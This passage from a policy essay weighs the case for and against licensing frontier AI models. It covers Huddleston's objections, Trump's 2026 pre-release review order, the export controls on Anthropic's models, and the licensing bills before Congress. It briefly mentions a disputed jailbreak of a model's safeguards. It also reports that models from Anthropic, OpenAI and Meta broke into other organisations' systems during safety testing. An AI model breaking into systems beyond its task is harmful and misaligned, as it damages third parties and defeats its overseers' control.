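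Under his plan, government, industry and civil society would develop the standards together. A new federal agency with AI expertise would convene these groups and approve and enforce the standards. He agreed with Huddleston that fraud and discrimination committed with AI need no new policy. But he thought existing regulators, whose statutes were written for the industrial age, were too often inadequate for other AI issues.

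Wheeler also draws the opposite lesson from the history of the internet. Huddleston sees a successful industry, but Wheeler argues that privacy, competition, truth and trust suffered because lawmakers let those who wrote the software make the rules. Both can be right, since an industry can grow quickly and still harm other people.

Wheeler's proposal addresses her argument about exclusion, because nobody would need a licence to compete. It does much less to address her fear of an agency that reaches everywhere, since his agency would set rules for everyone offering AI, whereas Altman's would have supervised a few large developers. Wheeler's own account of the FCC also gives reason to expect that industry would capture the new agency. The leading AI companies are already wealthy without exclusive licences, which weakens the possible reply that such licences created the wealth that bought influence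 at the FCC.

Elmo is also easier to regulate than AI, because engineers can measure a radio signal, whereas a standard for "truth and trust" would leave the agency a great deal of discretion. Manufacturers must also establish that a device complies before they sell it, often by testing it themselves. If Wheeler's agency required the same of AI models, some developers would see little difference between that and a licence.

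A less governmental version would resemble FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Huddleston's Cato colleague Frazier (2026) was also cautious about that idea in *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*. He wanted to limit new governance efforts to clear market failures and cases where regulatory uncertainty blocks important development.

### Harms that cannot be undone

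Huddleston relies on existing law, but supporters of licensing point out that damages cannot undo a pandemic. The threat of a lawsuit can still make a company more careful beforehand, and the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes to strengthen that threat. Under its model law, frontier developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes, meaning they would have to pay even if they had taken reasonable care.

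But no company can pay more than it has. If a developer worth $50 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, it can pay for at most 5% of it, so it has less reason to prevent the disaster. The institute itself describes harm too large for any victim or insurer to absorb. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that competition can lead companies to invest too little in safety, and that markets handle the most consequential risks poorly.

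Huddleston accepts some rules before harm occurs. In June 2023 she accepted regulation of specific applications that raise catastrophic, irreversible risks "that are likely to occur". Her transparency statement set a similar test, that the application be certain or highly likely to be catastrophic or irreversible. Thierer set a stricter test in an essay for the Technology Liberation Front, accepting an outright ban only if the danger was also tangible and immediate.

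Huddleston's test depends on whether harm is "likely", so it can pass a model that has a small chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose a model had a 1% chance of helping someone start a pandemic that killed ten million people. Few would call that likely, but the expected toll is 100,000 deaths, more than twice the number of people who die on American roads in a year. Most people would want somebody to check that model before its release.

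A Lawfare article, written while California was considering an AI safety bill in 2024, goes further and recommends a "maximin" strategy. This means choosing the policy whose worst possible outcome is the least bad, without waiting for better estimates of the costs and benefits. That recommendation seems too strong, because almost any powerful technology could conceivably cause a catastrophe, and holding AI back also has bad outcomes, such as diseases going uncured for longer.

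Huddleston's side can also fairly reply that the 1% in the pandemic example is invented, and that a regulator that could act on any small probability of an enormous harm could justify almost anything. But this is a reason to demand good evidence about the probability, not to require that the disaster be likely. Getting that evidence may mean testing the most capable models before release, whether or not the tester can also block the release.

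Huddleston (2026) has since allowed, in *Is There a Federal AI Framework?*, that cybersecurity might need its own narrow response. In September, she argued in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* (Huddleston, 2026) that there were better solutions, which balance the risks without shutting down innovation. For someone worried about a pandemic, it matters a lot whether those solutions work the first time. Societies made cars and aircraft safer largely by learning from crashes, and they could take that approach because each crash killed a limited number of people.

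## Government review of new models, 2024 to 2026

Huddleston's 2023 articles were about laws that Congress might pass. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order on AI without waiting for Congress to pass a law. Huddleston told a House subcommittee in March 2024 that he had exceeded his authority (*White House Overreach on AI*, Huddleston 2024). She objected most to his use of the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national security crises.

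Huddleston described the order as making developers of high-risk AI notify the government and submit to government-run "red teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. She accepted that Congress might choose such a permission-based approach. But Congress was already holding hearings and debating bills, and she did not think the president should impose one by stretching an emergency law.

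This overstates what the order did. It required developers of the largest models to report their plans and the results of their own safety tests, but not to wait for approval, which is closer to registration than to licensing. Her argument about power has held up better. She warned that authority is hard to take back from the executive, and that people who liked Biden's policy should not assume that only presidents who agreed with them would use such powers. President Trump revoked the order early in his second term, but by the summer of 2026 his own administration had gone much further than the order did.

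### Altman's reversal in 2025

In April 2025 Huddleston sent a statement to another House subcommittee, arguing that the AI market was competitive, from chips to models to applications, and that its early leaders might not last. Commentators had once worried about the dominance of Nokia, Yahoo and MySpace, but better products overtook all three. She was arguing against antitrust action against large technology companies, and she wanted to keep barriers to entry low. Her reasoning also applies to licences, since newcomers can displace a leader only if they can enter the market.

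The evidence since then is mixed. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published in August 2026 by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear American leaders. Altman had already described OpenAI and Google as the leaders in 2023, so those two have kept their position. But Anthropic, founded in 2021, shows that a young company could still join them.

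Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 and opposed the kind of approval he had once proposed. *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that he said it would be "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release. Asked whether a federal standards institute should set AI standards, he said he didn't think the industry needed it, though it could help. Microsoft's Brad Smith also urged a hands-off approach. Huddleston had worried in 2023 about OpenAI's and Microsoft's support for licensing.

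OpenAI no longer supported licensing in 2025, although with over 500 million weekly ChatGPT users it had more reason to shut out rivals than in 2023. This counts against the claim that incumbents want licences, but it does not show that Altman was sincere in 2023, because the politics had also changed. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, opened the 2025 hearing by attacking companies that had "foolishly" supported regulation, and the discussion focused on the race with China, where an American licensing requirement would not stop developers.

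The reversal doesn't undermine Huddleston's main argument, because a licence could protect OpenAI from competitors whether or not Altman asked for it. But she can no longer cite the companies' enthusiasm for licensing as a warning sign.

### The order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company withheld it from the public. Criminals with a similar model could break into computer systems faster than anyone could repair them. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House, which had set out to free AI from government constraints, was now preparing to become its gatekeeper. In May Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, used the phrase "just like an FDA drug", a comparison Marcus had made three years earlier.

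The policy was nearly abandoned before it began. Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May, with the heads of the leading AI companies as guests, but he called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had telephoned that morning to warn that a voluntary review could become licensing in practice and help China catch up. Steve Bannon and more than 60 of the president's supporters, by contrast, had just asked for mandatory testing.

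Trump signed a milder version of the order on 2 June. It asked developers to share their models for up to 30 days before release, down from a reported 90 in the draft. Frazier and Rozenshtein mention that companies released six models in a recent three-month period. At that rate, a 90-day review would keep about six models waiting at any one time, and a 30-day review about two.

The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the pre-release review as follows:

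1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which ones are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether its model is covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", organisations that get it early.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

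The order states that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The threshold depends on what a model can do, as Altman had preferred in 2023, but it is secret, so developers cannot look it up. It covers only cyber capabilities, not biological weapons, which were the most concrete fear at the 2023 hearings.

The law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) pointed out two days later that the order did not specify what would happen to a company that did not take part.

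### Anthropic and OpenAI hold back their models

On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5, a Mythos-class model meant for general use. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes Anthropic as saying that the ban applied even inside the United States and to its own foreign employees. Anthropic saw switching off both models for every customer as the only workable way to comply.

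An official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that the two sides disagreed about a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards that an adversary might exploit. Fable came back some weeks later with tighter restrictions, which passed users to a weaker model more often.

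OpenAI was the next company affected. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said the government had requested it instead of the open launch OpenAI had planned. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

In early August the administration finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, but declined to publish it. On 29 September, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters (December 2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal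 controls are due a month later. Independent audits were the third part of Altman's 2023 plan.

| 2026 | Government action | Could the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Order for a pre-release review of up to 30 days | Yes, according to the text |
| 12 June | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No, short of a court challenge |
| 26 June | Request to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 | Legally yes, but two weeks after the action against Anthropic |
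| Early August | Unpublished framework for the review | Yes, according to press reports |
| 29 September | Accord on safety teams and outside auditors | Yes |

Only the export controls were openly compulsory. The argument since has been about whether that one action made the rest compulsory too.

### The dispute over de facto licensing

Critics with very different politics think the government's review of new models became a licensing regime. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had called the June order an involuntary licensing regime from the start, and treated the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the steps together amount to one. The administration decided what standards a model had to meet, who got early access and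 when the public could have it, without explicit authority from Congress.

Conner (2026) returned to the subject in October in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article that calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Conner stresses that, because the framework is secret, much remains unknown, including which models it covers and whether companies may share them with foreign governments.

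Huddleston's Cato colleague Juan Londoño reached a similar conclusion in July. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) calls the White House's approach "a licensing system in disguise" and thinks it may be worse than actual licensing. He dislikes FDA-style approval because he expects it to lead to regulatory capture and political favouritism. But a regulator like the FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and if Congress had created the process, the government would also have to publish its reasons and allow appeals. Anthropic instead had to negotiate in private over a flaw that another private organisation had reported, and the public learned of the dispute from the press.

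Londoño concludes that companies that skip the voluntary tests can expect retaliation. In his account of Fable, however, Anthropic said that it had tested the model with government officials and received assurances that it was safe. If that is right, Anthropic faced retaliation for releasing the model even though it had taken part in the tests.

The Fable episode clearly resembles the withdrawal of a licence, since the government in effect took a model off the market after its launch. It is harder to show that companies needed permission to launch. Fable launched without approval, and OpenAI agreed to wait, so nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. "De facto licensing" fairly describes the two companies' position that summer, but two cases are weak evidence of a general rule.

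Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The motive is hard to judge because the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, trying to label the company a supply chain risk. Officials would have been easier to believe if they had published their evidence. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects more broadly that the June order relies on executive discretion and is an attempt to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

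In Conner's worst case, a president names his own party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other party's. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but the scenario closely resembles what Huddleston told Congress in 2024 about authority passing to people with other views.

Frazier and Rozenshtein saw the danger differently. Writing after the ceremony was cancelled and before the order was signed, they defended voluntary review because they thought the alternative was government access through back channels, on terms set case by case. They warned that a White House without an orderly process would improvise and overreach in an emergency. The action against Anthropic came less than three weeks later. By then the administration had signed the order but had not yet built the process, so the episode supports their warning but doesn't show whether a working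 review would have prevented the action.

### Who bore the burden

Huddleston predicted that licences would burden newcomers and protect incumbents. In 2026 the direct burden fell mainly on leading developers. Anthropic's newest product was unavailable for weeks and OpenAI had to delay a major launch, while smaller developers faced no comparable disruption. The August framework may add to the leaders' burden. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, cites reports that developers would have to hold a model in a high-security environment during the review and limit their own employees' access to it. That could hurt a company that uses each model to help build the next.

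The indirect effects may still favour incumbents. Only a handful of companies attended the officials' presentation of the framework, according to Nolan's source. The framework reportedly applies to closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, but not to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some observers expect this to help companies trying to catch up, since they face fewer obstacles. Some smaller and open-source developers fear instead that customers will prefer models that appear to have government approval. Both could be true of different customers, and nobody has yet measured either effect.

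Leaving out open-weight models also weakens the security case. US officials worry a great deal about the open-weight models released by the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, but the framework does not cover them. Restricting American open-weight models would not affect the Chinese ones either. In November, Huddleston (2026) argued in *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* that a policy keeping competitive open-source models from developing in the United States would harm the American AI industry's position in the world.

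The history of the order gives some support to Huddleston's worry about influence. Sacks was passing on the concerns of people in the AI industry, and the review became shorter as a result. But a company using regulation to exclude competitors would have asked for a longer one. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that by late June some in the industry were yearning for Biden-style regulation. They may simply have wanted rules they could read in advance. If large companies eventually ask Congress for formal licences, fear of arbitrary treatment will be at least as good an explanation as a wish to shut out start-ups.

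The Accord could matter more to newcomers if its standards became mandatory. Arnold & Porter warned in June that standards developed through voluntary schemes can become requirements in later regulation. An outside auditor is a trivial expense for Google or Nvidia, but a small developer would then face a fixed compliance cost that the six signatories had helped to define.

### The case for a binding law, and the bills before Congress

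Huddleston argued in 2026 that Congress should decide. That June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a 300-page draft bill on AI. In a post for the Cato Institute (2026), Huddleston welcomed it as a sign that Congress recognised the weakness of both a patchwork of state laws and "a series of impermanent White House executive orders". She did not endorse the bill's contents, which Cato's scholars had not yet analysed. She stood by her four principles from 2023, and compared predicting AI's future in 2026 to predicting the internet's in 1996.

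By the summer, Huddleston, Londoño and Conner all wanted a statute, but they disagreed about what it should say. Londoño wanted clear criteria that applied only to significant risks. Conner would let the president temporarily restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

One argument for making review binding is that a company can decline a voluntary review. The government must then either accept the risk or use a tool that Congress designed for another purpose, as it did with Fable. A law could instead set the grounds for blocking a model, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. It could also apply to every company above the threshold, so that careful developers would not be at a disadvantage to those that skipped the tests.

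Such a law is useful only if somebody can check compliance, which was the weak point of the 2023 proposals. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security) that the development and deployment of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Events in 2026 give their argument some support, since Anthropic and OpenAI both let officials examine models before launch. But the dispute over Fable's jailbreak shows that a developer and the government can examine the same model and disagree about whether it is safe.

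A review before release can also come too late. Nolan reports that by August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during safety testing. In OpenAI's case, the agents involved were evaluating an unreleased model. Requiring a licence for release would not have prevented that harm, because it occurred while the developer was still testing.

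The bills that followed vary in how much permission they require. Trahan and Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would license auditors rather than developers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), the largest developers would have to hire a licensed independent auditor. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce, who could consider an emergency order.

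The bill also placed fewer requirements on smaller developers. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish reports and disclose incidents. The annual audit would apply only to developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A company with a budget of $100 million a year could spend at most $300 million in that time, so it would be exempt from the audit even if its model crossed the computing threshold. In the sponsors' press release, reproduced by Capitol Releases, Representative Franklin said the bill covered only a handful of companies and not start-ups.

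Other proposals would give the government more direct control. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. On 14 September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to let the government block unsafe models and to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies. Huddleston published her post disputing that AI was about to end the world the same day. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, as Huddleston had wanted a federal framework to do.

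The proposal furthest from Huddleston's views is the Ban Superintelligence Act, backed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Wilkins (2026) explains in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that companies would need a permit from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work on "advanced" AI. The department would define "advanced" and could keep changing the definition. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years. The bill combines the licence and the agency that Huddleston opposed in 2023, and companies would need the permit before a model existed.

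By 4 December Congress had another three detailed bills to consider. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, is a full licensing regime. Developers of advanced models would need approval before each release, and independent organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.
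- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft and the only bipartisan text of the three, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before the company used them internally as well as before release, which addresses the summer's break-ins better than a release licence would. Most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.
- **The revised FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan on this version.

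MONITOR requires permission for each model, so it is the clearest test of Huddleston's 2023 argument. But it puts the regulator in an existing department and limits the licence to advanced AI, so her objection to an agency for all of AI hardly applies. None of the three bills had become law by early December. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control.
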